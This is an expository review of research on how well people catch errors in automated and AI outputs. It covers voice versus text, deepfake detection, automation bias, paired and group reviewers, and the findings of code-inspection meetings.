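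In a larger American experiment, reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 adults put twenty preset questions about subjects such as medication and travel to a simulated language model. Some saw the answers only as text. Others saw the same text while a synthetic voice read it aloud, so both groups could reread the answers equally easily. The people who also heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate.

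This study is the best evidence that a voice affects belief even when people can also read the text. It measured how accurate the answers seemed, not how well people told right ones from wrong ones, so it doesn't show that people miss more errors. The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, or on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. If people do as they say, a reviewer who listens to a report while reading it might believe it a little more but check it just as much.

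Hearing content instead of reading it may also change people's judgments even when no statement in it is false. Researchers at the University of Chicago report three experiments in which people judged the benefits of a new technology to outweigh its risks by more when they heard about it than when they read about it.

Stated distrust does not seem to make people more skeptical of an assistant's answers. In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they found the same statements more credible when they came from the assistants. A company that asks its reviewers whether they trust the voice assistant would learn little about how they treat its answers.

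IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports that Gaiser's doctoral research found that smart-speaker users rarely question the answers they hear, and proposed interactive functions to help them identify false information. These functions would work only if people used them. The programmers in the previous section could run tests but often ran only generic ones, so adding such functions to a smart speaker may not achieve much by itself.

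### Real and fabricated political speeches

In the second group of experiments, people judged whether a politician had really said something. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, most of which used speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with 2,215 participants in total. Half of the basic set of 32 speeches were real, and the other half were deepfakes, videos that software had altered so that the politician's lips matched words he never said.

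Two of the experiments compared the forms directly. The voices in the fabricated speeches came from actors imitating the politicians in one experiment, and from text-to-speech software trained on the politicians' voices in the other. The table gives the share of all speeches, real and fabricated, that people judged correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Form | Actors' voices (501 people) | Synthetic voices (1,006 people) |
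|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

Adding sound and pictures made people better at telling fabricated speeches from real ones, not just more suspicious. In the experiment with synthetic voices, some participants saw only 4 fabricated speeches among 20. Compared with transcripts, video with sound raised the share of fabricated speeches these participants caught by 27 percentage points and the share of real speeches they accepted by 12 points. The hit rate rose and the false-alarm rate fell, so d′ increased.

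Other participants in that experiment saw 16 fabricated speeches among 20, and they called speeches fake less often than the group that saw only 4. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect fakes to be so common. Nobody told the participants how many speeches were fabricated or whether their judgments were right. People who review AI outputs without feedback could also fail to notice that an agent has started making many more errors. Similarly, most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment failed to mention that their AI system had got worse.

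#### Synthetic voices and genuine pictures

The columns in the table come from experiments that differed in several ways, including whether participants received feedback. Another experiment allows a cleaner comparison. In it, 302 people watched videos of the same fabricated speeches with either an actor's voice or a synthetic one. They identified 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

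So changing only the sound removed much of the evidence people were using. The fakes date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well people would detect current ones. If newer software leaves fewer audible and visible faults, accuracy for audio and video should fall towards the level for transcripts, where people had little evidence except whether the words sounded like the politician.

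A genuine picture can also make a false voice more believable. In a further experiment, 206 people watched or listened to politicians' real speeches and judged whether the voice was the politician's or an actor's. Half of the speeches had an actor's voice, but the video was always genuine. In the table, the answer "this is an actor" counts as a flag. The rates are derived from Groh and colleagues' published regression results, and d′ and c from the formulas given earlier.

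| | Audio only | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Actors' voices correctly flagged | 85% | 75% |
| Real voices wrongly flagged | 24% | 16% |
| d′ | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| c | −0.17 | 0.17 |

Seeing the politician speak barely changed people's ability to tell real voices from actors' voices (d′), but it made them more willing to accept any voice as real (the criterion). They caught fewer actors, but also mistook fewer genuine speakers for actors.

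#### When nobody mentions fakes

In most of these experiments, people knew from the question that they should look for fakes. In the last experiment, the researchers asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech and counted how often they expressed suspicion.

| Form | Suspicion of fabricated speeches | Suspicion of real speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
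| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% |

Video still helped most, but people did not comment on two thirds of the fabricated videos. These percentages correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 for video and about 0.2 for both audio and transcripts. People may have had doubts they did not write down, so the figures probably understate what they noticed. Still, people can clearly miss a trace of fabrication in the output if they are thinking about something else. A reviewer assigned to check the stock figures might not remark on an odd voice in the recording.

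Showing people an obvious deepfake beforehand raised suspicion of fabricated speeches by 7 percentage points and of real ones by 6. A general warning of this kind seems mainly to lower people's threshold for calling a speech fake.

### Flaws in content and flaws in delivery

An AI output can have errors in its content, such as a wrong total or a sentence that contradicts the one before it, or in its delivery, such as a strange pause or mouth movements that do not match the words. Text, speech and video each hide some errors that another format would reveal.

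In the Tübingen experiments, the flaws were in the content. The assistant spoke false sentences in the same voice as true ones, so listening gave people no additional evidence about which were false, and it made going back to compare two statements harder. In the experiments by Groh and colleagues, the fabricated words were plausible enough that people who read them did little better than guess. Most of the useful evidence was in the sound and the picture, which a transcript leaves out.

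This explanation also fits some earlier research. Groh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or when read aloud. The falsehood was in the story, so a video would not be expected to expose it. They also describe an experiment with six political deepfakes that found no difference between text, audio and video. That result fits less well, but with so few fakes, a lot depends on which ones the researchers chose.

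The explanation remains an inference because no experiment described here included both kinds of flaw and presented each in every form. Researchers could test it by putting wrong figures in some copies of one AI-written report and glitches in the recorded voice of others. If the explanation is right, people should catch more of the wrong figures in text and more of the glitches in audio. If they caught more of both in audio, the explanation would be wrong.

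Poor delivery can also make reviewers doubt correct content. USC Today reports research by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Eryn Newman, who found that people believe information less when the sound quality is poor. Schwarz said, "Anything that makes you stumble, makes the information seem less true." A reviewer on a bad telephone line might doubt a correct figure just because of the crackle. With a clear synthetic voice, the risk is that the reviewer accepts a wrong figure because nothing in the delivery makes them stumble.

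*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) shows that people also criticize different things in each form. Participants compared AI answers either as text or as audio. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts. A reader praised it for giving several, whereas a listener complained that it had gone off course. Stray formatting symbols also bothered listeners more, because readers can skip them.

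These preferences are about style, but they could affect review. If a company has people rate its AI system's answers by ear, they will report long-windedness but may not report a contradiction. The voice also matters. On one measure, the gap between text and audio was 11 to 13 points with three synthetic voices, but only about 4 points with a fourth, which was not statistically significant. The Tübingen researchers used Alexa's voice in most of their work, so the size of their effect may not be the same for other assistants.

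In the warehouse's stock report, the flaw that matters is in the content. A synthetic voice reads "four hundred" and "forty" in the same way, so its delivery doesn't help the listener judge how much paint there is. Written text is better for checking the figure, especially with the delivery note next to it. In conversation, the warehouse manager might hesitate over a number they are unsure of. The experiments with voice assistants do not test that kind of evidence, because their synthetic voices gave no such cues.

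Suppose instead that the company receives a voice message from the manager approving an order for 400 pallets, and the question is whether the manager really sent it. How the message sounds is now evidence, and a transcript would remove it. But synthetic voices were much harder to detect than actors' voices even in 2023, so the reviewer should not rely too heavily on listening and could call the manager to check.

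### A robot's account of a shelf

Unlike the experiments above, *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024) gave people something to compare the output with. It also used errors that the system made by itself. In the study, 31 visitors to a science museum in Vienna placed six objects, such as wood glue and a measuring tape, on shelves. A Pepper robot scanned the shelves with its camera and reported each object's location, using speech, a picture on its tablet or both. Every participant tried all three formats and had to decide whether the robot's report was right.

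Participants usually judged correctly, which is not surprising with the shelves in front of them. The researchers found a mistake or inaccuracy in participants' judgments in only 9 of 93 interactions. Five of these came from the 31 interactions with speech alone, two from those with the picture and two from those with both. This pattern agrees with the Tübingen results, but nine cases are far too few to show a difference.

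In one case, the robot's spoken account left out three objects, and the participant accepted it as correct. The researchers suggest that this was because everything the robot mentioned was true. If the robot correctly says that the glue is on the top shelf, a listener may agree without checking what it left out. A picture stays on the screen, and people may expect it to match the whole shelf, so a missing object is easier to see.

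Omissions could cause the same trouble in a spoken stock report. An employee who hears twelve correct quantities has to remember that there should have been thirteen, whereas a written table can show an empty row. This advantage depends on the layout, since a written paragraph can omit the thirteenth product without leaving a visible gap.

Speech may have an advantage for this kind of task, because a person can look at the shelf while listening, whereas with a picture they have to look back and forth. Twenty-three participants preferred speech and the picture together, seven preferred the picture alone and one preferred speech alone. Participants also reported less frustration with the combination, and several described it as a double confirmation. But it was not really a second check, because the speech and the picture came from the same camera scan, so an object that the robot had failed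 to detect was missing from both.

Eleven of the 24 participants whose interviews the researchers analysed said they had tested the robot, for example by hiding one object behind another or turning it round. A remote reader of the robot's account could not have done this. These tests made errors more common but showed participants what the robot could not see. In the programming experiment, silent defects often remained because participants had no guess about what might be wrong, and trying to make the system fail is one way to form such a guess.

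People did not always report the errors they noticed. In 31 interactions, participants correctly identified the robot's errors on a questionnaire afterwards, but in 7 of those they had already told the robot that its account was correct. The study does not establish why. Saying "no" made the robot scan the shelves again, so some people may have wanted to avoid the wait, much as the online workers in *Bias in the Loop* flagged fewer figures when they had to type a correction. Others may have noticed the error only later, or found it awkward to contradict the robot in person.

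## Two or more people checking the same automated system

The reviewers described so far mostly worked alone. A company could instead have two people check every output, in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. The earlier calculation, in which a second person raised the share of errors caught from 70% to 91%, assumed that each person's chance of catching an error was independent of the other's. That may be wrong, because people who share a job may each check less, and people who look at the same screen may miss the same things. In experiments, the gain from a second person has often been smaller than the calculation suggests, and researchers sometimes found no gain.

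### Pairs in a flight simulator

The best-known experiments used a simplified flight simulator on a desktop computer. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and told the students what to do.

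The researchers made the aid fail in two ways. Six times, it gave no message about an event that needed a response, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. Another six times, it gave a wrong instruction, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not, and a student who followed the instruction made a commission error. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, so students had the information on screen to catch every failure.

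In one experiment, 80 students worked alone, half with the aid and half without. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid still helped overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

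The next experiment tested whether a second person would help. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events and also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. Each pair shared a simulator, so both students were physically present with each other and the system.

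Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusion in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

An experiment of this size could easily have missed a benefit of half an error, but it should have detected one as large as independent checking would produce. If one person misses 31% of events, two independent people would both miss only about 10%, cutting omission errors from 1.85 to 0.6. By the same reasoning, commission errors would fall from 3.25 to about 1.8 if either person could stop a wrong response. The co-pilots' multiplication problems may explain part of the shortfall, since a pair had less than two people's full attention. Those problems also make the experiment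 more realistic, because few workplaces pay a second person only to watch.

Skitka also mentions a companion study at NASA in which professional pilots flew in two-person crews. These crews also showed automation bias, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

#### What the instructions changed

The students received one of three sets of instructions, which had different effects on commission errors.

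| What the researchers told participants | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check the aid, because people tend to rely on such aids too much and make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a statistically significant difference. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but this had no detectable effect. Printing "please check carefully" at the top of every AI-written report would probably have little effect either.

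Even explaining automation bias did not reduce omission errors. One plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, but when the aid gives no message, they have to be watching the gauges already. An employee who has learned about automation bias might therefore check every figure in the stock report against the delivery notes, but still not look for a product the report leaves out.

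The reported results also cover only the planted failures. Participants who had learned about automation bias may have rejected more of the aid's correct instructions too. If so, the training may only have made them more likely to reject instructions in general, without improving their ability to detect the aid's failures.

### Why a second person may not help

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it than when working alone. Skitka describes an earlier experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

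A closely related idea is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others are responsible too. It can lead to loafing, but it can also keep people from reporting problems they have noticed. One employee may see the strange figure for paint and say nothing, assuming that the other has seen it and will report it. If both assume this, the error goes unreported.

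The simulator experiment did not measure how often each student looked at the gauges, so it cannot show that loafing cancelled the benefit of a second person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) measured checking directly in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. They found that people who shared the monitoring of an automated system cross-checked it less than people who had sole responsibility, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller when people expected the researchers to track their individual performance and tell them the results.

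In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 participants a task modelled on the control room of a chemical plant. Those who shared the monitoring made so many fewer cross-checks that adding a second person brought no overall gain. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job found 25% fewer automation failures than people who worked alone, and individual feedback restored the advantage of teamwork.

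How much a 25% drop matters depends on how many errors people catch when working alone. Suppose each warehouse employee catches 70% of errors alone and 25% fewer, or 52.5%, when sharing the job. If their misses are independent, two employees would catch 77% between them, which is still better than one working alone. But if each catches 90% alone, the same drop leaves each with 67.5%, and together they would catch 89%, slightly fewer than one working alone.

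The evidence on responsibility is less consistent. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with planted automation failures and tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites another flight-simulator study in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

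Individual feedback has the clearest support. A company could provide it by having two employees submit separate lists of doubtful figures before they compare notes, and by occasionally planting an error to see who finds it. A single list with both names on it wouldn't show who checked what.

Feedback would not help with errors that both people miss for the same reason. The pilot and the co-pilot read the same message from the aid, and both may have assumed it was correct. Two programmers who never think about refunds will both approve code that ignores them, however hard they work. Giving the reviewers different information would be more useful in such cases, for example by having one employee read the delivery notes while the other counts the pallets.

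### Groups that discuss an AI system's advice

The students in the simulator had a joystick to control and little time to talk, but other experiments gave people time to discuss each case. In the recidivism experiment by Chiang and colleagues, 326 participants from an online platform read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each one would reoffend within two years. Everyone also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm that several American states have used. Some participants decided alone, while others, who never met in person, discussed each case in an online text chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

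Groups and individuals were about equally accurate, but groups followed the algorithm more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. If overruling the algorithm counts as a flag, groups made fewer correct flags and raised fewer false alarms. This looks like a higher response criterion, with no clear change in sensitivity. When groups overruled a wrong prediction, they were more confident in that decision than individuals were.

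In the chat logs, group members used the algorithm's prediction as a starting point for their own and sometimes as a tiebreaker when they disagreed, which may explain how this happened. Two warehouse employees could do the same. If one thinks 400 pallets is plausible and the other doubts it, they may settle the disagreement by accepting the report they are supposed to be checking.

Groups whose members had more varied thinking styles relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate, so lower reliance is not necessarily a success. The groups also had little to discuss, because the profile gave only eight facts about a defendant. Unlike the employees with the paint, who could settle their disagreement by going next door, they could not look up anything that would settle the answer.

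#### Adding an AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that the group has to defend it. People in this role do not always argue convincingly, and they may worry about how the rest of the group will treat them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5.

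Participants again predicted reoffending and talked online. Each person made a private prediction, saw a recommendation from an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case, and then made a final prediction. The majority prediction became the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of RiskComp's training data. The system was 66% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate for those defendants.

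The devil's advocate argued against either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's majority view. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part throughout and replied to people. The version that argued against RiskComp and replied to people significantly improved how appropriately groups relied on the AI advice. Neither version that argued against the majority had a clear effect. This makes sense if the main danger is that everyone accepts the AI system's answer, since challenging the group does not necessarily make anyone examine the system.

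However, the improvement came mainly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data. It was much less clear for other defendants, for whom RiskComp's advice was worst and a challenge would have been most useful. An advocate that objects to every recommendation does not show the group which ones are wrong.

Participants who used the version that led to the most accurate decisions rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A company that chose between arrangements by asking reviewers how well their discussions had gone might therefore drop the one that worked best.

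### What discussion adds to a vote

A group may do better than one person because its members discuss the task, because it has more people, or both. To separate these effects, researchers compare the group with a nominal group, made up of people who work separately and whose answers are pooled afterwards.

In one laboratory experiment, students judged whether social media posts were true or false, either alone or in groups of three. The groups discussed each post aloud in the same laboratory and agreed on one answer. The researchers also drew random sets of three from the students who had worked alone and took the majority answer of each set. The table gives d′ calculated from the average rates, where an answer of "false" counts as a flag.

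| | Individuals | Groups that talked | Majority vote of three individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts judged false | 82.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| True posts judged false | 30.2% | 29.0% | 22.5% |
| d′ | 1.44 | 1.81 | 2.04 |

Groups that talked were better than individuals at catching false posts, and they did not wrongly reject more true ones. But this does not show that discussion improves detection, because the simulated votes did at least as well without it. Their overall accuracy was 84%, compared with 80% for the groups that talked, and the difference was not statistically significant.

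The researchers also simulated groups that counted as correct only if all three members had been right separately. These simulated groups caught 57% of false posts, far fewer than the real groups. This comparison is weak, though, because it treats every disagreement as a mistake. An organization that collected three separate answers would have some way of settling disagreements, even if only a vote.

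This is encouraging for a company with reviewers in different cities. Three contractors who never speak to each other might catch as many errors as three employees around a table, and nobody would have to arrange a meeting. The company would also have to choose how to combine their answers, for example by majority vote or by investigating anything that at least one person flags. Under the second rule, two independent reviewers who each perform like Reviewer A in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would together flag 91% of faulty outputs and 19% of correct ones. Their combined d′ would be 2.22, compared with 1.81 for one reviewer, but there would be nearly twice as many false alarms to handle.

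The students all saw the same posts, so they had little new information to share with each other. Discussion could be more valuable if one employee knew what the lorry had delivered and another knew how many pallets the room could hold. They could combine those facts in conversation, which a vote on their verdicts wouldn't allow. Research on software inspection has also compared meetings with pooled individual work, using a task closer to checking an AI agent's code.

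#### Finding the paragraph that an AI system wrote

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, found that working together online helped. They gave 49 freelancers 14 three-paragraph news articles and asked which paragraph of each a language model had written. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Participants first did the task alone, then discussed the same articles by text chat in groups of two or three. Each person could still submit their own answer after the discussion began.

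Average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% in ordinary groups and from 49% to 57% in groups joined by a chatbot that asked questions to encourage discussion. The chatbot made people participate more evenly and give more reasons, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

A simple vote would probably not have produced all of this gain. With 49 people in 20 groups, 11 of the groups must have been pairs, and a vote between two people who disagree is a tie. But some of the improvement may have come from taking another look, since everyone was seeing the articles for the second time and no one repeated the task alone for comparison. Recognizing a machine's writing also differs from finding an error in it, since an AI-written paragraph may be entirely correct.

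### Teams looking for errors in research code

Checking a social scientist's data and code is closer to reviewing a long AI output. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven one-day events in 2024 at which 288 researchers formed 103 teams. Each team received a published article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce some of the results, look for errors and suggest further tests of the findings.

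The organizers randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions: no AI, ChatGPT used as the team wished, or "AI-led". In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT had to do the work. Members were not supposed to read the article, data or code themselves, although they could ask ChatGPT for a summary. Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the article's claims.

| | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
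|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that could use ChatGPT freely. The evidence for this difference is borderline in a simple comparison (p = 0.049) but stronger after adjusting for differences between teams and events (p = 0.006). Teams with free use of ChatGPT found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that either way of using ChatGPT changed the number of false alarms.

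Brodeur and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people with an AI assistant passed some of the responsibility to it. This would resemble the flight simulator result, where students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the difference may be larger or smaller with current models.

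The AI-led teams did poorly partly because of the experiment's rules. Their members could not check the AI system's output against the original material. They also had to use ChatGPT's code, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing the documents from the effect of losing control of the analysis.

The average team missed about 85% of the errors that the organizers already knew were in the articles. The experiment did not include researchers working alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much the teams gained from having several members. Human researchers wrote the original code, and their mistakes may differ from those of an AI system.

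People attended the events either in person or virtually. Brodeur and colleagues recorded how each person attended, formed separate teams of in-person and virtual participants, and then assigned the teams to the AI conditions. They controlled for attendance type when comparing those conditions, but their main results do not compare the errors found by in-person and virtual teams.

The data are public, so another researcher could compare in-person and virtual participants, but the results would be difficult to interpret. The organizers did not randomly assign people to either group, and those who came in person may have differed in experience or motivation. Teammates could also work separately or together, so some people in the same room may have spent most of the day looking at their own screens.

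## Code inspection in a meeting, apart and at a distance

Software companies were comparing review meetings with the combined findings of people reviewing alone long before they had AI-written code to review. Their traditional method is code inspection, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. A few reviewers first read the code alone, then meet to go through it together while one of them records the faults. The author then repairs the code.

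Supporters of inspection meetings argue that reviewers find faults there that none of them found alone, because one person's remark gives another an idea. If they are right, a company with reviewers in different cities will miss some faults if it only collects their separate lists. Researchers have tested this claim with students and professional programmers since the 1990s, and mostly found that meetings uncover few additional faults. But a recent study of engineers at work found that people who sit near their teammates get more written feedback on their code, so being together may help in another way.

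### Faults gained and lost in meetings

A meeting gain is a fault that reviewers first find during the meeting. A meeting loss is a fault that someone found while reading alone but the team left off its final list, perhaps because the others were not convinced or nobody wrote it down.

Early estimates of the gains varied widely. Humphrey, who wrote a standard book on managing software development, put them at about 25% of all faults found. Votta's study of design inspections at the telephone company AT&T put them at about 5%, which means reviewers had found about 19 of every 20 faults on the final list before they met. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, describes a later AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections in which the gains averaged 33%. Many of those meetings produced no gains, while in some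 the rate was as high as 80%.

When McCarthy and colleagues looked for an explanation, they learned that AT&T's developers prepared in two ways. Some searched for faults while reading alone and used the meeting mainly to report them to the author. Others read only to become familiar with the code and searched for faults in the meeting. The second group will have more meeting gains even if they find no more faults overall, so a high rate may only show that reviewers postponed the search.

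The researchers also checked their notes on the code inspections and found usable records for 40% of them. In those, only 30% of the meeting gains came during or just after a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others simply because the meeting made them look at the code again. This count is rough, since a remark early in a meeting could help someone find a fault an hour later. But it suggests a fair test should give people who work alone a second look too.

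### Using the meeting's time to read alone

McCarthy and colleagues ran such a test in 1995 with seven teams of three graduate students in computer science. The teams inspected two requirements documents, which set out what a program should do. One described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The researchers had not planted any of these faults.

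Each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours. The teams used three methods, which differed in what people did in each session. The percentages are the average share of known faults that a team found.

| First session | Second session | Water-level document | Cruise-control document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for faults alone | Search again alone | 47% | 42% |
| Search for faults alone | Meet | 29% | 23% |
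| Read alone without taking notes | Meet | 38% | 15% |

Across both documents, teams that never met found 46% of the faults, compared with 23% and 19% for the two methods with meetings. These figures exaggerate the difference because four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, in which teams generally found a larger share of the faults, while six of the eight with a meeting used the other document. Comparing the methods on each document separately is fairer and still favours working alone, but three of the six resulting figures are each based on a single team.

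Teams that searched alone in the first session found similar numbers of faults at that stage, at least in the water-level document. The advantage of working alone came mainly from the second session, when people who read the document again found more new faults than people who met. Meeting losses averaged about 5%, too small to explain the gap.

McCarthy and colleagues called this a first run and drew no firm conclusions from it. The group later repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers. *Reducing Inspection Interval in Large-Scale Software Development*, by Perry, Porter and colleagues, reports that across both runs, inspections without meetings found more faults, and that very few particular faults were more likely to be found with meetings.

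*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) reports a separate experiment in which 24 groups of three used collaborative review software. Reviewing in meetings took significantly more effort than reviewing individually, but groups that met did not find significantly more defects. They did report fewer false positives (false alarms), and participants preferred to meet. Porter and Johnson then reanalysed their two experiments together in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* and found many similarities in the results.

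Two further studies compared real groups, which met, with nominal groups, which did not. In *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio had more than 100 undergraduates inspect requirements documents. The nominal groups did better, and the real groups lost more faults than they gained. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection*, a thesis on reviews of COBOL programs, reports that real groups found more true defects than the average individual but no more than nominal groups.

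Most of the faults that groups lost in Bianchi and colleagues' study had been found by only one member. That is a serious weakness, because the main reason to employ a second reviewer is to catch what the first one missed. If one warehouse employee spots the extra zero in the stock report and the other doesn't, they could talk themselves out of a correct objection in a meeting.

#### What a meeting is good for

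The results on false positives are more favourable to meetings. Johnson and Tjahjono found that groups reported fewer false positives, and the COBOL review groups also removed some from their members' individual lists. Every false positive takes the author time to check, and an author may stop reading a list carefully if it is full of them.

Inspection researchers rarely calculate d′, because a document has no fixed number of "correct outputs" on which to base a false-alarm rate. But removing false alarms can be valuable. Suppose the two independent reviewers from the earlier example, who had a combined hit rate of 91%, a false-alarm rate of 19% and a d′ of 2.22, discuss their flags and drop half of the false alarms and 5% of the correct flags. Their hit rate would fall to 86% and their false-alarm rate to 9.5%, raising d′ to about 2.4 even though they found no new faults in the meeting.

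The experiments therefore support searching for possible faults separately from deciding which ones are real. People can search alone and then discuss only the doubtful items. They may not need to meet in person, or even speak, for that discussion.

### Speaking and typing during an inspection

*Improving Software Inspections with Group Process Support* compared spoken inspections with typed ones. Thirty groups of students took part, ten in each of three conditions. In the first, groups inspected face to face with no shared record of their findings. In the second, they also met face to face but wrote their findings on large sheets of paper that everyone could see. In the third, members communicated only in text, which appeared in shared windows on everyone's screen, and they could all type at once.

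The groups that typed found the most defects. Their members reported fewer distractions and less domination by individuals than members of spoken groups without a shared record. Spoken groups that wrote on paper also reported fewer distractions, so a visible record probably explains part of the benefit. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the typed messages were reviewable, and several people could send them simultaneously.

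Typing had disadvantages too. Members of the typing groups felt more overloaded with information and were more likely to feel that the group had not taken in people's contributions. They also generally did not ask each other to clarify a finding, whereas people in the spoken groups sometimes asked why a colleague thought something was a defect. This may explain why the typing groups accepted their final list less readily than the spoken groups without a record. The group that is best at listing possible errors may therefore be worse at deciding which ones are real.

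Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl tested meeting software with 37 people in *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*. The software reduced the effort of meeting, helped inspectors identify false positives and reduced the number of true defects they lost.

### HyperCode at Lucent

The telecommunications company Lucent had reason to avoid meetings because its developers worked in several countries, and some offices, such as those in Denver and Sydney, shared no working hours. In the traditional inspections that Perry and colleagues describe, distributing the paper copies took a day or two, and reviewers had two weeks to prepare. The meeting usually lasted about two hours, but because of conflicting schedules, four or five weeks could pass between the start of an inspection and the end of the meeting.

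The company's researchers therefore built HyperCode, a tool for inspecting code in a web browser. The code's author chose reviewers from a form, and the tool notified them by email. A reviewer could click on any line number and write a comment, which the author and the other reviewers could see immediately. When the inspection closed, the author decided which comments required a repair, and a reviewer acting as moderator checked the result. Code review on modern platforms such as GitHub works in a similar way.

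Perry and colleagues estimate that HyperCode cut the calendar time of inspections by 20% to 25%. They call this evidence anecdotal because it comes from interviews with users. Teams often needed no meeting, and when they held one, it took about half an hour instead of two or three hours because only unresolved issues remained. Users also reported more minor defects and no fewer severe ones.

In *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections*, Perpich, Perry and colleagues (1997) explain that they had hoped to test HyperCode in controlled experiments, but developers adopted the tool too quickly for this to be possible. Their evidence that reviewers could do without meetings comes instead from almost 3,000 earlier inspections at the company. In some, the reviewers met to collect their findings, while in "desk" inspections they worked individually throughout.

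| | New code, desk | New code, meeting | Repaired code, desk | Repaired code, meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 202 | 441 | 2,152 | 197 |
| Average lines of code | 427 | 327 | 26 | 59 |
| Average faults found per inspection | 10.1 | 8.8 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Average faults found per 1,000 lines | 30 | 29 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Inspections with and without meetings found almost the same number of faults per line in new code. In repaired code, inspections with meetings found significantly more. Perpich and colleagues dismiss this difference as effectively zero because repaired code has so few faults. But the rate with meetings was about a fifth higher (3.7 compared with 3.1), which could matter to a company that relies on its repairs.

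A larger problem is that nobody randomly assigned the code to desk or meeting inspection. Developers may have held meetings about the repairs that worried them, and those repairs probably contained more faults. The table also counts only the faults reviewers found, and the number they missed is unknown. The table is good evidence that desk inspection did not fail badly, but it can't show that the two methods are equally good.

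#### Who reviews and what they look for

Other research at Lucent suggests that companies should focus more on reviewers than on meetings. Perry and colleagues report that the size and function of the code, together with the particular reviewers, explained 50% of the variation in how well inspections worked, while the way the company organized the inspections, such as the number of reviewers and teams, explained only 3%.

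An 18-month experiment on a live project also found that two reviewers were more effective than one and as effective as four. This is surprising, because reviewers of the same code rarely found the same faults, so extra reviewers should have found more. Reviewers in larger teams may each have searched less, as people did when they shared the monitoring of an automated system. The experiment did not establish whether this happened.

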